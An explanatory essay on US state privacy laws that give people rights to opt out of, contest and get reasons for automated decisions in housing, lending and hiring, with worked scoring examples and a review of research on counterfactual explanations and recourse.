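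For a renter, opting out of an automated decision is considerably different from appealing one, though businesses may see little difference because a person has to look at the application either way. If he opts out, the reviewer has no score to defer to, whereas on appeal she starts from a refusal and a low score, and he has to give her a reason to change her mind. The advantage of an appeal is that the software might still approve him, and he needs a human only if it doesn't. In housing, lending and healthcare, California's "right to opt out" is really a right to one or the other, and the business chooses which to offer.

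The hiring exception applies only if the employer uses the tool solely to assess how well applicants would do the job. The regulations exclude some things from performance at work, including union membership and interest in other jobs. So an employer whose software also predicts which applicants are likely to leave within a year would probably lose the exception.

The employer initially judges whether a tool "works" and "does not unlawfully discriminate." It must name the exception in its notice, but it doesn't need approval or have to show applicants any evidence. The draft rules would have required the employer to evaluate the tool for accuracy and discrimination, and to adopt policies and training to keep it accurate and nondiscriminatory. The California Privacy Protection Agency replaced these steps with only the requirement that the tool work and not unlawfully discriminate, to make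 the exception simpler to use. It also dropped a requirement that the tool be necessary for the purpose.

The new condition is stricter in one respect, because a tool that discriminates unlawfully fails it even if the employer meant well and tested the tool carefully. But an employer that has done no testing can claim the exception as easily as one that has tested thoroughly, and is less likely to discover that its claim is wrong. The rules also don't define how well a tool has to work, so software that picks good staff only slightly more often than a coin toss might pass.

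If the software that ranked everyone with a career gap last was unlawfully biased, the exception never applied and the employer owed every applicant an opt-out or an appeal. Breaching the regulations also breaches the privacy law, so the state could pursue biased hiring software as a privacy violation. But the job applicant was entitled to opt out only because the tool was biased, and she had no way of knowing about the bias.

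### Browser signals and agents

A person who objects to targeted advertising can turn on an opt-out preference signal, such as Global Privacy Control, and her browser will send the objection to each website she visits. Colorado, Minnesota and California require companies to respect such signals, but only as objections to targeted advertising or the sale of data (in California, its sale or sharing). The signals have no effect on profiling for a loan, a job or an apartment. California is revising its signal rules, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026), dated 8 October, keeps the same limit.

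Part of the reason is that a signal identifies a browser, while a significant decision is about a named person. In one of the agency's examples, a man visits a website without logging in, and the company can apply his signal to the browser but not to his account. The renter doesn't have this problem when he fills in a landlord's online form, because his name and the signal arrive together. Legislators could have extended the signals to such cases.

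There is a reasonable argument against applying the opt-out signal to significant decisions. Someone who turned it on two years ago to stop targeted shoe adverts probably didn't mean to give up a five-minute loan decision. She loses almost nothing by refusing the adverts, whereas opting out of a loan tool could mean a longer wait and perhaps a worse result. A separate signal for significant decisions would meet this objection, but none of the three states requires companies to accept one.

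Minnesota applies the same limit to authorised agents, who send requests on someone else's behalf. An agent can opt a resident out of advertising and data sales but not out of profiling, although parents and guardians can use all the rights for those in their care. In California, an agent with signed permission can opt someone out of ADMT, and Colorado also lets agents use the opt-out right. A tenants' association could therefore send a California landlord requests for 200 members, while in Minnesota each member would have to send their own.

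### Does opting out reduce bias?

Public figures on how many people opt out of profiling are hard to find, so any rate of use is an assumption for now. The California Privacy Protection Agency estimates that 5,233 companies, a tenth of those under the state's privacy law, will have to follow the ADMT rules, but that figure doesn't show how many requests they will receive. Minnesota controllers must keep records of appeals for at least 24 months and hand them over if the attorney general asks for them in an investigation. Those records could one day show how often companies refuse requests.

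Suppose a lender's tool approves 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, while human reviewers approve 50% of each. If each group has 1,000 applicants and 5% of them opt out, the tool evaluates 950 from each group and approves 570 from A and 380 from B. The reviewers approve 25 of the 50 people in each group who opted out. The totals are 595 and 405, so the gap in approval rates falls from 20 percentage points to 19.

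If a share *p* of each group opts out, the new gap is (1 − *p*) times the tool's gap plus *p* times the reviewers' gap. If the reviewers' gap is zero, half of all applicants would have to opt out to halve the tool's gap.

Members of the two groups are also unlikely to opt out in equal numbers if they know how the tool works. Opting out would lower group A members' chances from 60% to 50%, so only members of group B have a reason to do it. Even if everyone in group B opted out, the gap would still be 10 points, because group A would keep its 60%.

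These calculations assume that reviewers treat both groups alike. If reviewers instead approved 65% of group A and 35% of group B, the same 5% of opt-outs would widen the gap to 20.5 points. Opting out reduces bias only if the reviewers are less biased than the software, and the opt-out rules don't require companies to check whether they are.

| Who opts out | Reviewers approve (A / B) | Total approved (A / B) | Gap in points |
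|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | n/a | 60% / 40% | 20 |
| 5% of each group | 50% / 50% | 59.5% / 40.5% | 19 |
| All of B, none of A | n/a / 50% | 60% / 50% | 10 |
| 5% of each group | 65% / 35% | 60.25% / 39.75% | 20.5 |
| 5% of each group | 30% / 30% | 58.5% / 39.5% | 19 |

In the last row, the reviewers are even-handed but hold the opt-out against people. The legal scholar Scott Peppet described the logic behind this in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Suppose five renters know their own scores, which are 800, 700, 600, 500 and 400. The landlord can't see the scores, so he treats each renter as average, a 600. The two best renters show him their scores to get better treatment. The average of the other three is now 500, so the renter with 600 shows hers as well. That leaves 500 and 400, with an average of 450, so the renter with 500 also shows the landlord the score. The landlord can then work out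 that the last renter has the worst score, even though that renter has told him nothing.

Opting out of a score, like staying silent, can be taken as a sign that someone has something to hide. A loan officer may reason that people with good records have no reason to avoid the software, and approve only 30% of applicants who opt out. The gap in the table would then be 19 points, the same as with fair reviewers, but opting out would hurt people in both groups. Members of group B who opted out to escape a biased tool would cut their chances of approval from 40% to 30%. If group B distrusts the tool more, and 20% of its members opt out compared with 5% of group A, the gap grows to 20.5 points.

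It is uncertain how far this would happen in practice. Renters in examples like Peppet's know their own scores, but most real applicants don't, and some people opt out on principle or because they dislike sharing data. The more varied their reasons, the less an opt-out reveals about their records. California also forbids retaliation, but a reviewer who quietly marks someone down for opting out will rarely leave evidence. Hiding from reviewers which applicants had opted out would help, but California's opt-out rules do not require it.

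### Reasons that do not depend on averages

Reducing the average gap is only one possible purpose of the right, so none of this defeats the case for it. A person may reasonably want someone to read her explanation before refusing her a job, even if the answer is still no. Software that ranks her last for a two-year break from work can't understand that she spent those years nursing her father. Someone who cares about being heard benefits from a human decision whatever the approval rates are, provided the human reads what she wrote.

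Some people also know things about their own cases that make the average irrelevant. If the software rejects everyone with an eviction, it will reject a renter whose file mistakenly lists another man's eviction. A 50% chance with a human reviewer would be a large improvement for him, although it would barely change the totals for his group. Such people are the most likely to gain from an opt-out, and they can use it without proving that the tool is biased against anyone else.

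The argument that opt-outs put pressure on companies is the one most closely tied to bias, and it depends heavily on how many people opt out. Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications a year, 5% of applicants opt out, and each manual review takes 20 minutes. The 500 reviews would take about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks of one employee's time. The lender could save some of that time by fixing the tool and publishing its test results, but four weeks' wages is not much to a company of that size. A California lender could also avoid opt-outs altogether by offering appeals. The pressure would be much greater if news of a biased tool led half the applicants to opt out, or if an agent sent thousands of requests at once.

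## The right to question a decision, learn the reasons and have it reconsidered

A renter who has been refused can no longer opt out of the automated decision, but will want to know why it was made and whether anyone will reconsider it. Minnesota has let residents contest such decisions since 31 July 2025, and Connecticut has provided a narrower right to do so since 1 July 2026. On 1 January 2027, California will start giving people an explanation of how a tool reached its result, and Colorado will offer correction and human review under a new statute.

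### A score of 66

Suppose a screening service scores applicants with this formula, and the landlord accepts anyone with at least 70:

score = 100 − 20 per eviction filing − 0.5 per $100 of debt + 2 per year at the current address

An eviction filing is the document a landlord sends to a court to start an eviction case, and it can stay on record even if the landlord loses. The renter's file shows one filing, $4,000 of debt and three years at his address. He scores 100 − 20 − 20 + 6 = 66, and the landlord refuses him.

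If the eviction filing belongs to another man with the same name, removing it raises the renter's score from 66 to 86, and he passes easily. But if the filing is his, and a judge dismissed the case because he had paid his rent all along, there is nothing to correct, because the record is accurate: a landlord did once file to evict him. His score stays at 66 unless he pays off $800 of debt or spends another two years at the same address.

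### Minnesota's right, clause by clause

In the text published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the right to contest covers profiling "in furtherance of decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects, while the right to opt out covers only "automated decisions". A landlord who reads a renter's score and then decides for himself might refuse an opt-out because his decision was not automated, but he would still owe the renter an explanation.

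The renter may "question the result of the profiling". The statute doesn't define "question" or require the landlord to change the decision. The landlord must answer within 45 days, or 90 if he reasonably needs the extra time, but a reply that he stands by the score might be enough.

The renter is also entitled to know "the reason that the profiling resulted in the decision". The landlord could say that the renter's score of 66 is below 70, which is true but gives the renter nothing to check. The renter would argue that a reason has to identify what lowered the score, since otherwise he could hardly use the rest of the right. This reading is more sensible, though the statute doesn't specify how detailed the reason must be.

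The landlord must also, "if feasible", tell the renter what he might have done to get a different decision and what he might do in future. The feasibility condition applies only to this advice. With a points formula, simple arithmetic shows that $800 would be enough, so a landlord could hardly call the advice infeasible. It might be infeasible if the tool has thousands of inputs, or if nothing within the renter's control would change the result.

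The right to review the data goes further than Minnesota's ordinary access right, which covers only the categories of data a company holds. Under the ordinary right, the renter might learn only that the landlord has "court records". After being profiled, he can review the actual data used, see the filing and notice that the other man has a different date of birth. The landlord must withhold a few items, such as Social Security numbers, and say only that he holds them.

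Finally, if the decision "is determined to have been based upon inaccurate personal data", the renter can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated. The statute doesn't specify who determines this. Presumably the landlord does so first, and the renter can then appeal through the landlord's internal process and complain to the attorney general. A person doesn't have to carry out the re-evaluation. The landlord can run the corrected file through the same software, which would give the renter 86 if the filing was not his. The landlord doesn't have to keep the apartment free in the meantime. Unless the renter also gets the screening service to correct its own copy, the next landlord may see the same filing.

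A company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets when it answers any of these requests. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights in the formula might qualify, but the renter's own eviction filing would not, so the company could withhold the formula and still tell him that the filing and the debt counted most against him.

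The Minnesota Attorney General's Office publishes a template letter for using the right. A resident describes the decision and ticks boxes to request the reasons, the advice about past and future actions, and a copy of the data. The last box lets her "contest and request review of the outcome" whether or not the data was wrong, although the statute guarantees re-evaluation only if the data was inaccurate. The letter also has wording for authorised agents, whom the statute mentions only for opt-outs from advertising and data sales. A company could therefore refuse some of the letter's requests and still comply with the law.

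The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's guidance page, *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act*, follows the statute more closely. It gives the example of a person who was denied housing because of an outdated credit report and has the right to a re-evaluation. The page carries a warning that it is neither legal advice nor a guide to how the office would enforce the law.

### Connecticut's narrower version

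The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) followed Minnesota but weakened the right in three ways. It puts "if feasible" before the whole list of rights, so the phrase limits the rights to question the result, learn the reason and review the data. The act gives no right to advice about what to change, and it provides for re-evaluation only if the decision concerned housing.

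Kim argues that "if feasible" removes an incentive to build explainable tools, while Minnesota companies have to design theirs with explanations in mind. How serious this is depends on what feasibility means, which the act doesn't settle. If a company only has to do what its current tool allows, it can avoid the duty by buying a tool that nobody understands. If a regulator instead compares that tool with others the company could have bought, the exception is much narrower.

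The housing limit matters most to borrowers. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because her file includes someone else's debt. She can have the debt removed under Connecticut's general correction right, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider her application. She can reapply, though the interest rate may have gone up by then. The renter with the mistaken filing can have the decision reconsidered because it concerns housing.

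Connecticut may give companies less room than Minnesota to withhold trade secrets. The act protects trade secrets when companies answer requests for access, for a copy of the data or for a list of its buyers, but the clause on contesting decisions has no such exception. A company would probably reply that revealing a secret isn't feasible. The act also extended the access right to inferences about a person, so the renter can ask for the score unless disclosing it would reveal a trade secret.

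### California's right to information

From January, people in California can ask a company how its ADMT reached a significant decision about them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, an article for a professional association of privacy specialists, lists what the company must provide:

- the specific purpose of the tool;
- how it processed the person's data to generate the output, including the parameters and the output itself;
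- the outcome, and how the company used the output to reach it;
- how the company will use the output in future decisions.

California's access right covers more of the tool's workings than Minnesota's right to the "reason". A renter could learn his score, the three items behind it and perhaps their weights, though companies can withhold trade secrets. The access right doesn't entitle him to advice or a new decision, but he can correct the filing under the state's general correction right, and some companies will offer a human appeal in place of an opt-out.

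It also has a gap that Minnesota's right doesn't, because California's human-involvement exemption applies here too. Carla's recruiter read her whole application, so Carla would learn nothing about the score that may have counted against her.

### Colorado's 2026 statute

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination by their tools. It never took effect, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them respond.

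The enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "the lease or purchase of residential real estate in Colorado", so it applies to the renter's application. The legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, also includes housing, but Davis Wright Tremaine's summary omits it. The other fields covered are education, employment, financial and lending services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and public benefits. Exemptions for insurers and healthcare organisations may still leave the patient without these rights.

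The statute covers some people and companies that the privacy law does not. Employees and job applicants count as consumers, so the woman with the two-year career gap can use it. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the statute has no size threshold, so it applies even to a landlord with three apartments if he uses a covered tool.

It covers worse terms as well as refusals. A higher deposit is an "adverse outcome" if it is materially worse than what similar applicants get and is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to the home. An extra month's rent could easily have that effect on someone without savings.

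Colorado's law covers a tool if its output "materially influence[s]" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Unlike California's test, this one can cover a decision that a careful human made. Carla has rights in Colorado if the score led the recruiter to reject her, but probably not if the recruiter would have rejected her anyway.

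Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain how to get further information, such as the tool's name, developer and data sources. The person can then request the data and correct factual errors, but the statute does not require a company to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". The renter can therefore have the other man's filing removed, but he can't use the right to correct errors to demand a score of 86. For that he needs the last right, human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

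A review counts as human review only if the reviewer has the authority to overturn the decision and the training to review it, considers the relevant evidence, and does not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limitations and main factors. A company may withhold trade secrets from its notice to the renter, but it must tell the renter that it has done so.

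### Colorado's unfinished rules

The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the notice, correction and review by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office filed a first draft on 11 August, published a revised draft on 6 October and accepted comments until 26 October. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued final rules, so the details may still change.

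Colorado's statute requires companies to describe the decision and the tool's role, but doesn't explicitly require them to give reasons. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a company to state its principal reasons specifically, and "internal standards or policies" would not be specific enough. If a score was one of the reasons, the company would have to disclose it.

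However, the draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a specific reason. A landlord could presumably write "rental history and level of debt", add the score of 66 and leave out the filing. The renter would learn of the filing only if he asked for the underlying data.

In a comment on the October draft, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), graduate student Kerry Thornhill identified much the same weakness. An applicant can do little if she is told only that an employer considered "employment information". But if she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record or dispute how the employer applied its requirement.

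The August draft has stronger rules on human review. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be independent of the person who made the original decision. The reviewer could not use an automated tool for the review and would have to give written reasons that address the evidence. A company would weigh factors such as its size, the cost and the harm to the person when deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, and it would have the burden of proving that a review is unreasonable. A review would be presumed reasonable for a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need".

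Three of the draft's examples show how this would work:

- A property company refuses to renew a lease after its tool counts several rental violations. Investigations had cleared the tenant of some of them, but the tool had no record of this. Running the tool again would be pointless, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence.
- A tenant has no violations and has always paid on time, and all her data is correct, but the tool still predicts that she won't pay. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and must have the tool checked. The company then has to fix it and repeat the decision, or decide on the evidence from scratch.
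- A shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer finds that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low. She can stop there, without examining any other evidence.

The lease example is similar to the case of the renter with the dismissed filing, and suggests he could get a reviewer to consider the judge's decision. The store card example is less encouraging for anyone who objects to the tool's design, because a tool can work as intended and still be biased.

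Timing would remain a problem. The landlord could take 30 days to send the notice and another 45 to complete the review, so a renter who asked for a review as soon as the notice arrived might still wait 75 days. The draft would suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". That is much easier to do for a tenant who wants to stay in her home than for someone applying for an empty apartment.

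The two sides of the consultation wanted opposite changes. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Some concern the test for whether tools "materially influence" a decision. Byte Back reports that the August draft offered two versions of this test. Both presumed that a tool had influenced a decision in certain circumstances, but companies could rebut the presumption more easily under the second. The October draft adopted the second version. The Chamber welcomed this but still objected that the presumption applies whenever the decision-maker saw the tool's output and reached a result consistent with it.

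As the Chamber points out, a careful reviewer may agree with a tool for her own reasons. But the company can rebut the presumption, and it has the records that would show how the reviewer decided, while the renter has no way to prove what the reviewer was thinking.

The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply "deterministic, pre-set human criteria", such as fixed cut-offs, and this would do more damage. The renter's score comes from a fixed formula that someone wrote in advance, so on a broad reading the exclusion would cover it, even though the formula alone decided his application.

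The Chamber also opposed a duty to identify every source of data by name, including the suppliers of a company's suppliers. Tracing a record through several data brokers could be difficult. But a renter whose record includes another person's filing needs to know which database supplied it, or the next landlord will see the same mistake. A duty to name at least the immediate supplier seems reasonable, and the Chamber was willing to accept something close to that as a fallback.

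It asked for at least twelve months to comply once the final rules are out. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, other business groups at the 26 October hearing also complained about the timetable, and about possible conflicts with existing laws. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, called the draft a positive step but warned that many of its provisions would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

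### The four states compared

| | Minnesota | Connecticut | California | Colorado (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 31 July 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What if a human made the final decision? | Still covered | Probably covered | Not covered if the human's involvement meets the state's test | Covered if the tool materially influenced the decision |
| Job applicants | Generally excluded | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
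| Reasons | Yes | If feasible | The tool's logic and output, and how the company used them | The tool's role; the August draft adds the principal reasons |
| Advice on what to change | If feasible | No | No | No |
| Reconsideration | If the data was inaccurate | If the data was inaccurate, only for housing and if feasible | Only if the company offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Human review, if commercially reasonable |
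| Trade secrets | Company may withhold them | No explicit exception for this right | Company may withhold them | Company may withhold them but must say so |

### What would have changed the decision?

Minnesota's duty to give advice resembles the counterfactual explanation, an idea from computer science. Such an explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "with $3,200 of debt instead of $4,000, you would have passed". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A company can produce one without publishing its formula or understanding how its neural network reaches a result, because a program can try altered versions of a person's file until one passes.

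The program should find a small change, because telling the renter that he would pass with no debt and twenty years at his address wouldn't help him. If *x* is his file and *f*(*x*) is his score, the program looks for the altered file *x′* with the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) for which *f*(*x′*) is at least 70. To compare dollars with years, Wachter and her co-authors divided each change by how much that item typically varies between people. Suppose renters' debts typically differ from the median by $2,000, and their time at an address by two years. Paying off $800 then has a distance of 0.4 and waiting two years has a distance of 1, so the program recommends paying off the debt, even though a renter with no savings might well prefer to wait.

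Advice is also useless if nobody could follow it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), by Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu, addresses this problem. It defines recourse as a person's ability to change a decision by changing things she controls. Its method considers only those changes, and it can show that some people have no realistic option. For example, a renter with three eviction filings, no debt and a new address has 40 points, and she can reach 70 only by staying at that address for fifteen years.

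Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera stressed in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that a change in one part of a person's life can affect others. Suppose the renter follows the advice and waits two years, while his unpaid debt grows by 10% a year. He will owe $4,840, and his score will be 100 − 20 − 24.2 + 10 = 65.8, leaving him slightly worse off.

The tool may also change. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju, 2021) showed that advice based on one version of a model can fail when the company updates the model. If the screening service raised its penalty from 0.5 to 0.6 per $100 of debt, a renter who had paid off $800 would score 66.8 and be refused again. Minnesota's statute doesn't require the landlord to honour his earlier advice.

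Gunnar König and colleagues found in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) that advice can stop working because people follow it. If many applicants do so and the company retrains its tool on their new records, the standard may shift. König and colleagues proved that this can happen when the advice concerns something that predicts the outcome without causing it. Years at an address might be an example, because reliable tenants may tend to stay longer without the long stay being what makes them reliable.

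The most worrying result on bias comes from Dylan Slack and colleagues' *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). They trained models that seemed to offer different groups equally difficult ways to change a decision. But when they slightly altered the files of one group, the explanations showed ways that were up to 20 times easier. An auditor who looked only at explanations for the unaltered files would have thought the models fair.

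Advice such as "pay off $800" is still accurate and useful when the tool uses a simple formula that rarely changes. A person should rely on such advice less as the tool gets more complicated or the advice takes longer to follow.

### Accurate data and an unfair rule

The rights to correction and re-evaluation help when the data is wrong. But the renter with the dismissed filing objects that the formula treats a case he won as a loss. Minnesota and Connecticut don't entitle him to a re-evaluation on that ground.

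His best argument in either state is that accuracy depends on purpose, since a company's reason for using the data matters under both statutes. A filing without the judge's decision accurately records what a landlord once did, but it is misleading evidence of whether someone pays his rent. A sympathetic regulator might accept this argument, but it stretches the word "inaccurate", and a landlord could reasonably answer that every item in the file is true.

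Colorado's human review could help the renter more if the final rules keep the lease example. The reviewer would consider the dismissal and might give him the apartment. But the screening service could keep using the same formula, and the next renter with a dismissed filing would have to ask for her own review.

Suppose 100 renters from each of two racial groups apply for apartments. They all have $4,000 of debt and three years at their address, so those with no eviction filing score 86 and pass, while those with one score 66 and fail. Ten people in group A and 25 in group B have a filing, so 90% of group A and 75% of group B pass. If a fifth of each group's filings belong to someone else, and everyone affected has them removed, the pass rates rise to 92% and 80%, and the gap falls from 15 percentage points to 12.

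Correcting the records helped both groups, and it helped group B more because more of its members had mistaken filings. The remaining gap comes entirely from accurate records. If most of those cases were dismissed and the filings do little to predict who pays rent, the formula may have an unlawful disparate impact. Each refused renter would be told, truthfully, that an eviction filing lowered their score, but not that filings were more common in one group.

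### The case for a fuller right, and the objections

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made the best-known American case for a stronger right in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). Urban became chair of the California privacy agency's board that year. Kaminski and Urban model the right on due process, the constitutional principle that the government must give people notice and a fair hearing before taking away something important. Private companies now make comparable decisions with AI, and they argue that people should be able to contest those too. They want this right alongside rules that make companies check their systems in advance.

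They classify possible rights by whether they consist of precise rules or open-ended standards, and by whether they offer only a procedure or also substantive grounds for winning. Minnesota provides a modest procedure and one clear ground for winning, which is inaccurate data. A fuller right might let the renter argue that a dismissed filing should not count at all, and might protect him during the dispute. American credit card law already gives customers similar protection by letting them withhold the amount of a disputed billing error while the card company investigates, whereas the renter has to look for another apartment.

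Cost is a serious objection to such a right, especially for small companies. A landlord with three apartments and no staff can't appoint an independent reviewer, because he made the decision himself. Colorado's August draft partly allows for this by requiring independence only "whenever feasible" and by taking a company's size into account. The expense also varies greatly with the tool. A screening service could automatically print the main reasons for a points score, while explaining a complex model usefully might require a specialist. Crenshaw complains, with some justification, that Colorado's officials have not published an estimate of what their rules would cost.

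Companies also worry that people will game their tools. A renter who knows the formula could borrow $800 from his brother, pay off a credit card and pass with a score of 70, although he owes as much as before. But if a tool measures things that matter, the landlord should be glad when applicants improve them. Tools that rely on weak proxies are the easiest to game and are also more likely to be unfair, so this objection is partly a criticism of the tool.

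The Chamber also raises trade secrecy, fearing that competitors could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. This would be possible with the renter's formula, which has four unknown numbers (the starting score and three weights). Four renters with suitably different records could pool their scores and calculate all four numbers. A model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to reconstruct.

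Useful advice can reveal more about how a scoring system works than a score does. A competitor who knows that the renter had 66 and needed 70 can work out from the advice "pay off $800" that each $100 of debt lowers the score by half a point. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan described this tension between helpfulness and secrecy in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), and warned that a company has unchecked power over which explanation it gives. The screening service could truthfully tell the renter either to pay off $800 or to wait two years. If it mentions only the wait, he may never find out that he could have had the apartment next month.

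## Who is left out in housing, employment and healthcare

People can opt out of an automated decision or contest it only if a privacy law covers them, the company and the data. These laws usually list housing, employment and healthcare decisions as significant, but in most states they still leave out something that renters, job applicants and patients each need.

### Thresholds and exemptions

A privacy law usually applies only to companies that handle data on a minimum number of people. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-576. Scope; exemptions* sets the threshold at 100,000 consumers a year, or 25,000 if the company also gets more than half its gross revenue from selling personal data. Colorado uses the same numbers, but its lower threshold applies to a company that gets any revenue or discount from selling data. Colorado's law, as reproduced on FindLaw, also covers companies of any size that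 hold biometric data, but only for that data.

California's law covers a for-profit company that meets any one of the three tests Francis lists: having annual revenue above $25 million (a figure the state adjusts for inflation); buying, selling or sharing the data of 100,000 people or households; or earning at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. Under the revenue test, the law can cover a large landlord that holds data on relatively few people.

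Few landlords would handle the data of 100,000 people through renting alone. Suppose a company owns 10,000 apartments in Virginia, with two tenants in each, and fills 3,000 vacancies a year, with ten applicants for each. It handles the data of about 50,000 people, which is half the threshold. Visitors to its website might push it above the threshold, because browsing data counts if the company can reasonably link it to an identifiable person.

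Minnesota also exempts small businesses, as the US Small Business Administration defines them, from almost all of its privacy law except a consent rule for selling data. The cut-offs vary by industry and depend on yearly receipts or the number of employees, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act (“MCDPA”)*. With a cut-off of $30 million, for example, a landlord who charges $1,500 a month per apartment could own 1,600 apartments and still be exempt.

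Large companies may be exempt for other reasons. An entity-level exemption covers a whole organisation, while a data-level exemption covers only certain data it holds. Suppose a large hospital company also runs a gym open to the public. Virginia exempts any organisation governed by federal health privacy rules, so the gym's members have no rights against the company under the state's privacy law. Colorado exempts patient records but not the company itself, so members there can still ask to see or delete their gym data.

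A privacy law can list a field and still exempt most of the organisations that make decisions in it. Virginia's law lists lending, insurance, education and criminal justice, but it exempts financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. These institutions generally include insurers as well as lenders. Virginia also exempts colleges, non-profit organisations, and state and local government bodies. Its law therefore covers hardly any criminal justice decisions, since governments make nearly all of them. Minnesota's law covers colleges, but those that the state's Office of Higher Education regulates have until 31 July 2029 to comply.

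### "Employment opportunities" without job applicants

The woman whose application no recruiter read has a more basic problem, because in states other than California she is probably not a "consumer" when she applies for a job. Yet those states' privacy statutes list "employment opportunities" among the decisions people can opt out of. The clauses below come from the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Section 6-1-1303 Definitions*, the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions* and its section on exemptions, and the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Consumer Digital and Data Privacy*.

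| | Who is not a "consumer" | Which job data is also exempt | What the list includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | "an individual acting in a commercial or employment context, as a job applicant" | "Data maintained for employment records purposes" | "employment opportunities" |
| Virginia | "a natural person acting in a commercial or employment context" | Data about applicants and staff, if "collected and used within the context of that role" | "employment opportunities" |
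| Minnesota | "a natural person acting in a commercial or employment context" | Data about applicants and staff, if "collected and used solely within the context of the role" | "employment opportunities" |

Courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, so a lawyer would look for people who can lose an employment opportunity without acting as job applicants.

Someone browsing a job board at home might be covered because she has not applied for a job. If the site predicts which vacancies will interest her and never shows her the better-paid ones, she could lose an "opportunity" before she knows it exists. The same issue arises when a social network shows an advert for engineering jobs mainly to men. This reading fits Colorado's text best, because a law that excludes a "job applicant" may still cover someone who is only looking. Virginia and Minnesota cover only decisions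 in which the controller itself provides or denies the opportunity, and a job board would argue that only employers do that.

Data brokers, which collect and sell data about people they may never deal with, are another possibility. A broker could turn a woman's shopping and browsing records into a reliability score and sell it to employers. The records come from her private life, so she can reasonably argue that she was a consumer when the broker collected them. But the broker doesn't hire anyone, which is again a problem in Virginia and Minnesota. A broker that sells such scores to employers may also fall under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, discussed below, and the state laws exempt activity that the act regulates.

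On the most persuasive reading, the exemption for job data doesn't cover data that an employer already holds for another reason. Suppose a Minnesota supermarket chain screens job applicants using their loyalty-card records, and marks down a woman who buys a lot of medicine. Those records would fall outside the exemption because the chain collected them from her as a shopper. If the law already excluded everything about every applicant, the word "solely" in the exemption would be pointless.

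The chain would answer that the definition of "consumer" excludes her anyway, and that legislatures often exclude the same thing twice to be safe. The dispute depends on whether a person is classed as a consumer by her role when the company collects her data or by her role when the company uses it, and the statute doesn't settle this. The shopper has the better argument, because otherwise a company could avoid the law by reusing household data for hiring.

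Official guidance gives job applicants a little support. The Minnesota Attorney General describes data from job applications as exempt "so long as the data is used only in those contexts". The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that residents have rights when they act in an individual capacity, as opposed to, for example, acting for a business. A job applicant is not acting for a business, but a short example on a web page can't override the statute. The Virginia Attorney General's public summary, *The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act* (2026), doesn't mention job applicants.

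The phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" comes from European law, which protects workers and job applicants as well as consumers. American drafters may have kept employment on the list of decisions with such effects while limiting their own laws to consumers, without noticing the mismatch.

Some legislators still seem confused about whether job applicants can opt out. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), a bill that two committees approved, proposed that employers tell applicants about the privacy law's opt-out, but it didn't propose changing the definition of "consumer," which excludes applicants. The drafters may have believed that applicants already had the right to opt out, but requiring notice would not give it to them.

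None of these readings helps the woman with the career gap, because the employer ranked her using the application she sent. She would have to rely on other laws.

### New laws for job applicants

Connecticut enacted a separate AI law, SB 5, in May 2026. According to the state Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), which covers rights beginning on 1 October, the law requires employers to give written notice when they use AI to make a decision that affects the terms, privileges or conditions of employment. It also bars them from using AI to discriminate against employees, which counts as employment discrimination under the state's existing Fair Employment Practices Act.

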